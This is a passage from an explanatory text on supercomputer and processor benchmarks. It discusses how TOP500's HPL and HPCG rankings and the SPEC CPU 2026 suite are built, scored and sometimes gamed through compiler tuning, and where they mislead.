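The program starts with the equation that has the largest coefficient of x, here the one with 4x. This choice, called pivoting, avoids dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. Subtracting a quarter of that equation from the other one leaves 2.5y = 5, so y = 2. Substituting this into 4x + 2y = 20 gives x = 4.

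The operation count follows from the same procedure. To remove the first unknown from a large system of n equations, the program changes about n² coefficients, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each, or 2n² operations. For the next unknown, the system is one row and one column smaller, so the program needs about 2(n − 1)² operations, and so on. The total is about 2n³/3. A system of 10,000 equations takes about 667 billion operations, and a computer that solves it in 133 seconds scores 5 gigaflops.

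The check in step 4 guards against a machine that is fast because it computes incorrectly. Moler writes that a large error has more than once exposed a fault in hardware or system software.

TOP500 credits a machine with 2n³/3 operations for solving n equations instead of counting operations during the run, so it has to make sure that the machine performs that many. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore bans Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than usual. An entrant who used it would finish sooner and still get credit for the operations the machine skipped. The rules also exclude programs that compute in lower precision and then refine the answer, and programs that imitate 64-bit arithmetic with whole numbers.

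As a result, finding a way to solve equations with fewer operations cannot raise any machine's score, and the list does not measure such progress. Programmers can still improve the order of the operations and their division among processors. Moler attributes part of the growth in LINPACK results to these improvements.

The ban on lower precision affects the ranking too. TOP500 publishes a separate table for HPL-MxP, a benchmark that allows mixed precision. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the main list, is fourth in that table with 7.92 exaflops. It uses only general-purpose processors and has no special hardware for low-precision arithmetic. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is second on the main list but leads the mixed-precision table with 16.7 exaflops.

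### A problem that grows with the machine

The original benchmark used 100 equations and didn't let testers change anything in the program, even the comments. The Cray-1 needed about a twentieth of a second for that problem. At LineShine's speed it would take about a third of a trillionth of a second, far too short to occupy a machine with almost 14 million processor cores. Dongarra later added a version with 1,000 equations that let testers choose the solver. The version behind the TOP500 lets entrants choose both the software and the number of equations.

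Letting testers choose n, the number of equations, in practice replaces many rules. HPL runs fastest on problems that nearly fill the memory, so entrants who want a high score have to use the whole machine. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests filling about 80 percent of memory. When n is 10,000, a matrix of n² numbers at eight bytes each takes 0.8 gigabytes, about right for a computer with one gigabyte. Because n can grow with memory, the same test fits machines that differ in speed by a factor of millions. This was much harder with the NAS benchmarks, which came in a few fixed sizes.

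### Measured speed and peak speed

The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the best speed measured on HPL, and it decides the ranking. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, calculated from the design alone by multiplying the number of operations the processors can complete per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. TOP500's example is an Intel Itanium 2 processor, which completes four operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 6 gigaflops. If it solved the 10,000 equations in 133 seconds, its measured speed would be 83 percent of its peak.

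Makers like to quote a machine's peak speed, which no program can exceed. Ranking by peak would reverse the order of the two leading machines. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops on HPL, 80 percent of its 2.736 peak. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings with more than two quintillion calculations* puts El Capitan's peak slightly higher, at 2.821 exaflops, but El Capitan reached only 1.809 on HPL, or 64 percent.

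### Thirty-three years of growth

The fastest machine of June 1993 ran at 59.7 gigaflops. In November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026), it was LineShine at 2.198 exaflops:

2.198 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (5.97 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36.8 million

That is a little over 25 doublings in 401 months, or one every 16 months.

Growth was faster than this average until mid-2013 and much slower afterwards. The record doubled about every 13 months over the 20 years to June 2013, when the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 took the lead with 33.86 petaflops. It then doubled every 26 months over the next 13 years, until LineShine took the lead in June 2026. Both periods end with a new record, so the difference does not come from ending one of them just before an old record was broken.

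Strohmaier and colleagues looked for the cause in the machines themselves. They counted processor sockets, the slots that each hold one processor chip, and left out machines with special processors. Speed per socket rose 1.45-fold a year throughout. The number of sockets in a new machine rose 1.29-fold a year until 2008 and only 1.07-fold a year afterwards:

| | Speed per socket | Sockets per machine | Product | Growth seen on the list |
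|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2008 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| After 2008 | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.55 | 1.55 (500th system) |

The chips were improving as fast as before, but buyers had almost stopped building bigger machines, so the TOP500 trend partly reflects spending. In *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, Prickett Morgan (2026) notes that growth in recent years has fallen below a doubling every two years, and he also blames budgets much more than technology. Speed per chip is a better measure of how fast the technology improves. Speed per dollar would be better still, but the list does not give it.

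### Waiting for memory

When Dongarra and Moler timed their 23 computers, arithmetic was slow, and a machine that was fast at LINPACK was usually fast at other scientific work. Arithmetic has since become much faster relative to memory, and many programs now spend most of their time waiting for data.

HPL hardly ever leaves the processor waiting for data. For n equations, it has n² coefficients and performs 2n³/3 operations, or 2n/3 operations per coefficient, which is nearly 6,700 when n is 10,000. The processor can fetch a block of numbers once and use it many times before it needs the next one. Buddy Bland, who directed the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, told Moler that he could tell from the steam above the cooling towers when his staff were running LINPACK.

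Most large systems of equations in science are instead sparse, meaning that almost all their coefficients are zero. For example, an engineer simulating the air around a wing might divide it into a million cells. The pressure in each cell depends directly only on the neighbouring cells, so each equation has a handful of non-zero coefficients out of a million. Programs that solve sparse systems typically read a coefficient, use it for one multiplication and one addition, and move on to the next.

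Suppose a processor can perform 1,000 billion operations a second but can read only 50 billion numbers a second from memory. If the engineer's simulation performs two operations on each number it reads, it runs at 100 billion operations a second, a tenth of the processor's peak. Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed might nearly double its HPL score, but the simulation would run no faster.

Dongarra and Mike Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories designed HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) to test this kind of work. The program starts with a guess at the solution of a sparse system, measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equations, corrects it, and repeats. Every round requires another pass through the data, much of it in an irregular order. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists these machines as the ten fastest in June 2026:

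| System | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, US | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier, US | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| HPC7, Italy | 572 | 5.95 | 1.0% |
| Aurora, US | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| LUMI, Finland | 380 | 4.59 | 1.2% |
| CHIE-4, Japan | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |
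| Alps, Switzerland | 435 | 3.67 | 0.8% |
| Leonardo, Italy | 241 | 3.11 | 1.3% |

LineShine and El Capitan both run HPCG at about 1 percent of their HPL speed. Dongarra describes the HPL and HPCG results as bookends, with most real programs somewhere between them. But for programs like HPCG, HPL overstates LineShine's and El Capitan's speed by a factor of about 100, and Aurora's by about 180.

For rankings, the differences in this share between machines matter more. As a share of HPL speed, Fugaku's HPCG speed is 6.5 times as high as Aurora's. Aurora is 2.3 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only about a third as fast on HPCG. A laboratory that simulates air or water might do better with Fugaku, even though it is older and five places lower on the main list.

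Such reversals are uncommon. HPL and HPCG put 38 of the 45 possible pairs of these ten machines in the same order. LineShine, for example, beats El Capitan by 22 percent on one benchmark and 26 percent on the other. But the ten could include only machines with good HPCG results, and some large systems are missing. JUPITER Booster, a German machine that ranks fifth on the main list, has no submitted HPCG result.

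### Dongarra's case for and against his own benchmark

Dongarra has criticised HPL more thoroughly than most of its opponents. He told Sieslack that in the early 1990s machines ranked in much the same order on HPL as on full-scale applications, so makers who designed for HPL also improved their machines for those applications. That correlation has since weakened, especially for programs that solve differential equations, which include most simulations of weather, fluids and structures.

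He also argued that HPL can do harm. A designer who aims for a high score may add arithmetic units that applications cannot fully use, or make other choices that don't suit the programs people run. He expected the gap between HPL scores and real performance to grow, and warned that the quickest way to reach an exaflop might be to build a machine "very unattractive for real applications".

He gave the interview around 2015, years before any machine on the list reached an exaflop. Five have done so since. Four of them are among the six fastest on HPCG, and the fifth, JUPITER Booster, has no HPCG result. Machines built for a high HPL score have therefore not turned out useless for memory-bound work. Aurora comes closest to what he feared. It exceeds an exaflop on HPL but scores lower on HPCG than an Italian energy company's machine that is little more than half as fast on HPL.

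Dongarra still wants to keep HPL for tracking history. He argues that other benchmarks would correct individual rankings but would be much less likely to change the long-term trend.

Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues compared results on HPL, the equation-solving test, with the speeds of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, which goes each year to a scientific program that performs exceptionally well on a supercomputer. For each year from 1993 to 2014, they compared the winning program (for 2014, the fastest finalist) with the top HPL result. The programs ran at about half the HPL speed on average. Their speed grew 1.85-fold a year, compared with 1.89-fold for HPL.

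Strohmaier and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the two series, but any two quantities that grow exponentially for two decades will correlate highly. The growth rates are better evidence. The difference between yearly growth factors of 1.89 and 1.85 compounds to a factor of about 1.6 over 21 years, during which both speeds grew several hundred thousand-fold.

The prize-winning programs are not typical, because experts tune them for the largest machines and the committee picks a different one each year. The share of HPL speed they reach also depends on the program as well as the computer. Japan's Earth Simulator ran an atmospheric simulation at 74 percent of its HPL speed in 2002 and an earthquake simulation at 14 percent in 2003.

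HPCG offers a more recent check, with a less comfortable result. In June 2021 Fugaku led the TOP500 with 442 petaflops, as Strohmaier (2021), in *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking*, recorded. It also held the HPCG record, now at 16.00 petaflops in the official table. El Capitan and then LineShine overtook it on both. From Fugaku to LineShine, the best result grew as follows:

| | Fugaku | LineShine | Growth | Per year, June 2021 to June 2026 |
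|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL (petaflops) | 442 | 2,198 | 5.0-fold | 38% |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 16.00 | 22.00 | 1.4-fold | 7% |

At these rates the HPL record doubles in a little over two years, while the HPCG record takes almost eleven, so the trend over this period depends heavily on the benchmark.

Much of the difference comes from the starting point, however, because Fugaku is unusually good at HPCG for a machine of its HPL speed. One exceptional machine can distort a chart of records for years. From Frontier to LineShine instead, both scores rose by a factor of about 1.6. But Frontier never held the HPCG record, so this comparison doesn't measure growth in the best result.

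The two growth factors in the table differ by a factor of 3.6, which would matter little over the whole history of the list. If HPL had overstated total progress since 1993 by that much, the true doubling time would be about 17 months instead of 16. Dongarra's claim is sound for a trend over decades, but it fails for the last five years if progress is measured by the best result on each benchmark.

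The same figures also help explain why HPCG is worth running. Strohmaier argues that an additional benchmark should change some of the rankings, because one that reproduced the TOP500 order would add nothing. HPCG does change them, but it has always covered far fewer machines than the TOP500. By about 2015 it had results for some 40 machines.

### Why Blue Waters stayed off the list

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois refused to enter its Blue Waters machine in the ranking. William Kramer, the project's deputy director, gave the reasons in *Top problems with the TOP500* (2012). He had the approval of the National Science Foundation, a US government funding agency.

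His first objection was that the task, solving dense equations, gives no insight into most of the methods scientists use. He wrote that this mismatch would get worse as memory and the connections between processors became the limiting factors.

Kramer argued that, for the same money, NCSA could have filled Blue Waters with graphics processors (GPUs), which do arithmetic very quickly, and spent less on memory and storage. The machine would have had three to four times the peak speed and almost certainly held the top place for quite a while. But many science teams would have found it very hard to program, and it could have run far fewer of their applications. He wrote that other centres had made this trade and ended up with unbalanced machines.

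He also complained that the list rewards spending. A centre with twice the budget can buy a machine roughly twice as large, and without a price beside each score, nobody can tell a good design from an expensive one. The socket counts by Strohmaier and colleagues support him, since they show how much of the growth until 2008 came from larger machines.

Another complaint was that some systems appeared on the list while still being assembled in a factory, months before any scientist could use them. Early listing overstates the computing power available on a given date. It distorts the trend less, because if machines always enter about six months early, the whole curve shifts by six months and the doubling time stays the same.

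Kramer proposed listing only machines in full service, requiring each machine's price and details of its memory and storage, and replacing HPL with a set of complete applications like the one NCSA had used to specify Blue Waters. If these changes weren't made, he suggested that centres stop taking part.

Strohmaier and colleagues answer that nobody ever meant the TOP500 to guide purchases or designs, and that buyers should test the applications their users run every day. This is good advice, but it doesn't address Kramer's objection that funding agencies and politicians look at the ranking anyway. Dongarra himself grants that makers have designed machines for HPL.

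The stronger argument for keeping HPL is that it is hard to replace. A set of complete applications is closer to real use, but someone has to adapt every program to every new design, as SPEC does for its much smaller machines. Graph500, a ranking for data-intensive work that started in 2010, had results for fewer than 200 systems five years later, including an iPad. A more realistic benchmark with few entrants would have been little help in tracking three decades of progress.

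Kramer noted that many government and industry sites were already staying off the list, which limited its value as a historical record. His own remedy, keeping Blue Waters off the list too, made that record a little less complete.

### The machines that are missing

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, or 5.4 percent, the lowest share in the list's history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The Next Platform (2025) counted 45 new systems a year earlier. Until about 2012, an average of 190 systems were new in each edition, enough to replace the equivalent of the whole list in 16 months. At 27 per edition, that would take more than nine years.

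The speed needed to enter the list rose 7.3 percent from June, to 2.857 petaflops, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian report on the new edition. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4 percent. At that pace, the yearly increases would be 15 and 9 percent, compared with 91 percent a year before 2008.

*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to companies that run large AI data centres and take up much of the new hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated that five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Открытые системы. Most such AI clusters never appear on the list, though Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with 561 petaflops, is in seventh place.

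If laboratories are buying fewer supercomputers because AI companies outbid them for chips, the list shows a real slowdown in scientific computing. But it may greatly understate how fast the world's largest computers are growing, because the largest new ones may not be on it.

AI companies may also see little point in running HPL. AI models mostly use arithmetic with far fewer digits than HPL's 64-bit arithmetic, and recent AI chips are built for this lower precision. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a system of Nvidia AI processors, reaches 135 petaflops on HPL but about 3.3 exaflops, 24 times as much, on the mixed-precision version. A company that published only the HPL figure would make its cluster look small, and even a complete set of HPL results would be a poor guide to progress in AI hardware.

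Other machines are missing from the list for reasons unrelated to AI. The Next Platform reports that China's national laboratories and NCSA run HPL on new machines but do not submit the results. Prickett Morgan names two Chinese systems that should have been near the top for years, OceanLight with a peak of 1.5 exaflops and Tianhe-3A with 2.05, and suspects there are more. Before LineShine appeared, the top score on the list was probably lower than the best existing machine could reach, and part of the jump in June 2026 may reflect China's decision to enter.

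Some machines on the list arguably don't belong there. Cloud providers and telecom companies, mostly in China, have entered many systems that, Prickett Morgan writes, do no real scientific computing. He leaves them out and analyses only the new machines on each list. The cloud and telecom entries affect the averages, the entry threshold and each country's share, but not the record at the top.

### The list and the robot race

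The TOP500 and the Beijing half-marathon both rank only those who enter. China's laboratories stayed away from the list, as Unitree did from the first race, so in both cases it is hard to tell how much later records reflect progress rather than new entrants. Kramer decided against filling Blue Waters with GPUs. That design, like Honor's winning robot with its long, light legs, would have suited the test better than the work most buyers have in mind.

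Two races can show only that the second winner was faster. A chart of 68 editions of the list shows that growth slowed, and the counts of processor sockets explain much of the slowdown.

The list's rules have also changed less than the race's. Every edition has used LINPACK, with a fixed operation count for a given problem size n, while the race organisers changed how they treated remote control after a single year. Entrants to the list can also choose a larger n for a faster computer, whereas the race still uses a course of fixed length, which tests faster robots for less time.

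Supercomputers and the robots differ most in the evidence connecting scores with real use. For supercomputers, HPL scores can be compared with 22 years of prize-winning programs, and a second benchmark shows where HPL misleads. No one has published anything similar for the robots. That would take a trial in which the robots that ran the half-marathon also worked a full warehouse shift, to see whether those that finished the race also kept working.

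## SPEC CPU: processor tests built from real programs and replaced every few years

SPEC's committee picks a few dozen real programs to test processors, including a compiler, a chess engine and a model of ocean currents. It keeps them fixed for some years and then replaces most of them. The TOP500, by contrast, has used the same task, HPL, since 1993, although few scientific programs resemble it. SPEC's test stays closer to everyday computing than HPL, but no single series of scores covers every suite from the first to the latest.

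The seventh SPEC CPU suite, SPEC CPU 2026, came out on 5 May 2026. The earlier ones date from 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2017. The new suite has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the 2017 suite (SPEC, 2026). The 52 come from 38 applications, 14 of which appear in two versions. Scores depend on the processor, memory and compiler, so a better compiler can raise a machine's score without a hardware change.

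### A committee of competitors

The committee includes AMD, Arm, Dell, HPE, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and Oracle, many of which compete to sell processors or the computers that contain them. Its chair, Silber-Chaussumier, writes in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites* that the members do disagree, but that each company benefits more from a test buyers trust than from one skewed in its favour.

The committee also has practical safeguards, described in *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026), its own account of the new suite. Members try out every candidate program on x86, Arm, Power and RISC-V processors, the four main families that their companies make. All the machines must produce the same answers, within a small tolerance. The committee often excludes programs that appear to have been tuned in advance for one member's chips. It is also wary of small test programs written by its own members,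 which is partly why it turned down one inspired by the financial industry.

Makers test their own machines. In its run rules, SPEC assumes the tester is honest and states that it employs no independent auditor. It relies instead on disclosure and peer review. A tester must describe the hardware, software and settings in enough detail for others to obtain the same parts and reproduce the score. The committee reviews each result before it appears on SPEC's website. Testers may publish elsewhere without review, but they must follow the same rules or label their figures as estimates.

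In the common task framework, by contrast, a neutral referee does the scoring. SPEC's reviewers have an interest in the outcome, but they also know how to tune a computer for a benchmark and have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in a rival's result.

### Choosing the programs for 2026

SPEC ran a public search for programs from February 2020 to March 2023 and adopted 24 of the 33 candidates. The rest of the suite came from the committee's own research and from earlier suites. *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from the University of Texas at Austin, counts only nine of the 38 applications as carried over. Even these have newer source code or different inputs.

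To become a benchmark, a program must do the same amount of work on every machine, and many programs don't. Gmsh, which divides a shape into small cells for engineering simulations, refined its cells in repeated rounds, and the number of rounds could vary by 30 percent with the compiler or with tiny differences in rounding, so the committee switched off that phase. It rejected HiGHS, an optimisation program, because only a trivial problem would have guaranteed equal work. MiniZinc looks for solutions that satisfy a set of constraints. Its users presumably hope to find one, but the committee chose problems that have no solution so that every machine would have to search through all the possibilities.

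Programs also have to run on every maker's processors without instructions written for particular chips. This requirement kept out the AI programs llama.cpp and whisper.cpp. According to Madhav and colleagues, the portable versions of both spent 95 percent of their time in one inefficient loop. Speeding up that loop would not have helped people who use the real programs. The committee also had trouble checking llama.cpp's answers across machines. It tried recording the text from an earlier run and feeding it back to the model piece by piece, but this made the test even less like normal use.

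The same problem ruled out the most common encryption methods and two formats for internet video and audio, AV1 and Opus. The new suite drops the 3D graphics program Blender and the video encoder x264, both in the 2017 suite, without replacing them, as heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* noted with surprise.

SPEC's (2026) poster about the new suite lists three programs under artificial intelligence: the chess engine Stockfish, the Othello program NTest and the translation program Marian. A buyer who wants to run a large language model on ordinary processors will learn little from them. For future suites, the committee is considering optional libraries written for particular chips, alongside a portable version of each program. Scores would then depend partly on how much work each chip maker put into its library, but SPEC already accepts a similar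 dependence on compilers.

### What independent tests found missing

Li and colleagues ran the new suite on nine systems with processors from Intel, AMD, Ampere and Nvidia. They used the processors' built-in counters to record events such as memory delays and wrongly predicted branches. They then compared the suite with its predecessor and with two specialised suites: DCPerf, which imitates data-centre services, and MLPerf, which tests machine learning.

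The 2026 suite resembles data-centre work more than the 2017 suite did, mainly because its larger programs make it harder for the processor to fetch instructions in time. But DCPerf makes this harder still, and MLPerf makes heavier use of vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. A chip designed for the kind of work in DCPerf or MLPerf may therefore do that work better than its SPEC score suggests.

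This is indirect evidence about real use, because two programs can have similar counter readings and still respond differently to a new processor. Studies of this kind usually average the readings over a whole run. *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026) points out that these averages hide changes within a run, since a program with fast and slow stretches can have the same average as a steady one.

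Another weakness of SPEC's throughput test is that it fills a computer with copies of the same program, whereas a cloud server usually runs many different programs at once. The new suite has an experimental mode in which each core starts at a different place in the list of programs and works through all of them. With this mode, Li and colleagues brought instructions completed per clock cycle to within 13.7 percent of DCPerf's. SPEC has not yet decided how to score it.

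They also found that four or five programs from each of the suite's four groups preserve 96.4 to 99.9 percent of the group's behaviour. Most of the 52 benchmarks therefore add little information about a processor. The extra programs are still useful because they reduce what a maker can gain by tuning for any one of them.

### From run times to a single score

The four groups separate integer programs from floating-point programs, and tests of speed from tests of throughput. Integer programs, such as compilers and databases, work mainly with whole numbers and text, while floating-point programs, such as physics simulations, calculate mainly with fractions. Speed is how quickly a computer finishes one copy of a program, and throughput is how much work it completes when it runs many copies at once. The speed groups have 13 programs each, and the throughput groups have 14 integer and 12 floating-point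 programs.

The tester first divides the time a reference machine needed for a program by the time the tested machine needs. In SPEC's own example, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds for the Othello program and another computer took 2,956.313:

37,556 ÷ 2,956.313 = 12.70

To score throughput, the tester divides the reference machine's time by the tested computer's time and multiplies the result by the number of copies the tested computer ran. The reference machine ran one copy of a smaller Othello test in 638 seconds. A computer that finished four copies in 294.95 seconds scored 4 × 638 ÷ 294.95 = 8.65.

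The reference machine for the 2026 suite is a Lenovo server with a 32-core Ampere processor from the late 2010s. SPEC chose an old machine so that modern ones would score above 1. The suites of 1989 and 1992 used a VAX-11/780, whose processor ran at 5 megahertz.

The overall score for a group is the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. With this average, the choice of reference machine doesn't affect how two computers compare. Suppose a group has only two programs. System A needs 100 seconds for program 1 and 400 for program 2, while system B needs 200 and 50. Reference machine X takes 800 seconds for each program. Reference machine Y takes 3,200 seconds for program 1 and 800 for program 2.

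| Reference machine | System | Ratio, program 1 | Ratio, program 2 | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| X | B | 4 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Y | A | 32 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Y | B | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

B is twice as fast as A by the geometric mean, whichever reference machine is used. By the ordinary average, B is twice as fast with machine X as the reference but slightly slower with machine Y, so someone could change which computer ranked as faster by choosing a different reference machine.

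The algebra is short. If the reference machine takes r₁ and r₂ seconds, A scores √(r₁/100 × r₂/400) and B scores √(r₁/200 × r₂/50). Dividing B's score by A's cancels r₁ and r₂ and leaves

√((100 × 400) ÷ (200 × 50)) = √4 = 2

The same cancellation works for any number of programs.

The geometric mean gives every program equal weight, so doubling the speed of any one of the 14 integer throughput programs raises the score by 5 percent, no matter how often the buyer runs that program. The choice between speed and throughput matters even more. Among the first results that Tom's Hardware selected, the fastest server on integer speed scored about twice as high as a MacBook Pro (8.26 against 3.9), but the fastest on integer throughput scored about 15 times as high (1,270 against 82.7).

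### How much tuning to allow

SPEC distributes its programs as source code, which each tester has to compile. The compiler's settings, called flags, can greatly affect how fast the programs run. Scores would reflect a way hardly anyone uses computers if SPEC banned all optimisation, but would partly depend on how long a manufacturer's engineers had spent tuning the compiler settings for each program if it allowed everything.

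SPEC therefore defines two scores. For the base score, the tester must use the same compiler, and the same flags in the same order, for all programs in a group that share a programming language. The rules allow a few exceptions, such as flags a program needs to run. The base score is meant to show the performance available to a user who cares about speed but doesn't want to tune each program separately.

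For the peak score, the tester may choose different flags for each program. The tester may also compile a program, run it on a practice input, and recompile it using information from that run. Every published result must include the base score, while the peak score is optional.

In the sample from Tom's Hardware, no peak score is more than 6 percent above the base score, and many are identical. Some testers may not have tried extra tuning, so the figures don't show how much tuning could raise scores. But they suggest that for recent machines the choice between base and peak seldom matters as much as the choice between speed and throughput.

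A bigger difference between test and use may come from the compiler itself. Most published results use a compiler from the processor's maker, while many companies use the free compilers GCC and LLVM. The 2026 rules put results from these community compilers in a separate category, so buyers can look for scores produced with the kind of compiler they use.

### Matrix300 and the Intel compiler

The 1989 suite included matrix300, a program that did little except multiply 300-by-300 matrices. It spent nearly all its time in a single line of code. Compiler writers found that they could split the matrices into small blocks, so that the processor used each number many times before fetching the next, much as HPL does. The program then ran several times faster on the same hardware. An eightfold gain on one of the suite's ten programs would raise the overall score by 23 percent.

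SPEC left matrix300 out of the 1992 suite. The technique used to speed it up was legitimate and also helps other programs that multiply large matrices, but most buyers' programs gained much less. The current committee avoids programs that spend most of their time in a few functions, and the single loop in the portable llama.cpp would have encouraged the same kind of tuning.

A more serious case came to light in February 2024, when ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported that SPEC had added a warning to many results obtained with an Intel compiler. The affected program, 523.xalancbmk_r, converts XML documents into web pages. SPEC ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data to apply a transformation of "narrow applicability". The warning now appears on a result that SPEC (2023) first published without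 it.

SPEC cited rule 1.4 of the 2017 run rules, which is meant to encourage optimisations that work for a wide range of programs. It stopped publishing results that used this optimisation, but left the old results in its database for historical reference. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reported that more than 2,600 results were affected.

Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate by the technology site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9 percent. That score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so xalancbmk alone would have had to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09 to the tenth power) to produce the gain. The result with SPEC's note is for a server with two Intel Xeon Gold 6326 processors, which scored 282. Without a 9 percent gain it would have scored about 259.

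The optimisation also distorted comparisons between chip generations. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server from the affected generation with one with newer Intel processors and a later compiler that lacked the optimisation. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk, although its processors had nearly the same design and ran at higher clock speeds. If a new chip is really 10 percent faster, but the compiler raised the old chip's score by 9 percent, the published improvement is less than 1 percent.

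The case shows that peer review can work, but slowly. SPEC acted against Intel, one of its largest members, by putting public warnings on thousands of results. The warnings appeared about ten months after SPEC published the Xeon Gold result in April 2023, when Intel had already removed the optimisation from its compiler.

The 2026 rules are more explicit and ban any "benchmark special", an optimisation tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independently written software. A compiler maker can normally clear a disputed optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least part of one independent real-world program by more than 1.75 percent, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimisation to the median of ten without it. This is a low bar, since an optimisation could double the speed of a SPEC program and pass by making an unrelated program 2 percent faster.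 But if there is evidence that the optimisation depends on information from the benchmark, the committee has to weigh the case by other criteria.

The committee also made the suite harder to tune for. More of the programs now run several different inputs, so a trick that works for only one input gains less. And making one program 2.4 times as fast raises the score by about 6 percent in a group of 14 programs, compared with about 9 percent in a group of 10.

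### Changing from one suite to the next

Unlike a percentage of correct answers, a SPEC score has no maximum, so the suites don't become saturated in the usual sense. They still become outdated as compiler writers get to know the programs, software changes, and the problems become too small for newer computers. The most demanding programs in the 2026 suite need 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 in the 2017 suite. An HPL tester can choose a larger problem for a larger machine, but SPEC enlarges most of its problems only when it replaces the suite.

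SPEC planned to replace the 2017 suite with the 2026 suite in two steps, according to dates Tom's Hardware reported at the launch. From 11 August 2026, anyone who submitted a 2017 result to SPEC's website would have to submit a 2026 result with it. From 3 November, SPEC would stop accepting 2017 results. Testers may still use the old suite and publish their scores elsewhere if they disclose that SPEC has retired it.

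While testers must report both scores, they produce pairs of results from the same machines, which are useful for comparing the suites. SPEC offers no conversion formula. It tested some unnamed systems on the 2017 suite and on drafts of the new one, and found only a weak correlation between the scores.

ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* reports more agreement between the 2017 and 2026 suites, based on an independent test of three computers with chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. With one copy of each integer program, the 2026 scores were between 55 and 58 percent of the 2017 scores. For floating-point programs, they ranged from 54 percent for the Intel chip down to 46 percent for the Nvidia chip. Lower scores are normal because the new reference machine is faster than the old one. The order of the three computers stayed largely the same, although the Nvidia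 chip did somewhat worse relative to the others on the new suite. The sample is small, and the site used the same free compiler for the new suite on all three machines, while makers usually choose their own.

Because no formula converts scores from one suite to the next, any chart of processor speeds breaks at each change of suite. Madhav and colleagues mention long-term studies that nevertheless use SPEC scores to put generations of processors on a common scale. The usual method is a simple form of linking, which is to find machines with scores on both suites, calculate the average ratio between those scores, and multiply all the scores on one suite by it.

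The result depends on which machine's ratio is used. A computer that scored 10 on the old floating-point programs would score 5.4 on the new ones by the Intel chip's ratio, but 4.6 by the Nvidia chip's, a difference of 17 percent. A chart from 1989 to 2026 needs six such joins. If all six were off by 17 percent in the same direction, the chart would misstate total progress by a factor of about 2.6, or 2.6 percent a year over the 37 years. That yearly error would matter little if processors had improved by 30 percent a year, but a 17 percent error at a single join could hide most of the progress between two neighbouring generations.

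Errors in the same direction are quite possible, because compilers get better at running a suite during its lifetime. Suppose this tuning adds 9 percent to scores over the life of each suite without making other programs any faster. When SPEC replaces the suite, makers have not yet tuned for the new programs, so the gap between test and use shrinks. But linking the suites at that point matches untuned new scores to old scores that include the 9 percent, which carries the old gap into the new series. By the end of the seventh suite, the linked chart would overstate progress by a factor of 1.09⁷, or about 1.8.

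Replacing the suite helps a buyer who compares this year's machines, but linking scores across suites can undo the benefit for someone who studies the long-term trend. Retesting some old computers on the new suite, with current compilers, would be better than linking. SPEC writes its programs in standard languages partly so that they will run on older hardware, but somebody has to keep the old machines and run the tests, and a full run of one group of programs can take more than a day.

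### Testing the buyer's own programs

SPEC does not claim that any standard benchmark can replace a test of the buyer's own application. To run such a test, the buyer has to isolate the relevant code and remove confidential data. Comparing ten servers also requires access to all ten and someone who can set up each of them properly. This may be worth the cost for a company that plans to buy thousands of servers, but a small firm that needs two will probably rely on published scores.

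Such a firm can still compare results for individual programs instead of overall scores. SPEC publishes the result for every program in a group, so a firm that mainly runs Python software can look up the Python interpreter and ignore the chess engine. This comparison is approximate, because SPEC modified the programs to make them portable and warns that they may perform differently from the versions people normally use. For the last few candidates, a short trial with the firm's own software would be more informative, even if nobody else could reproduce it.

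## Official fuel-consumption tests for cars

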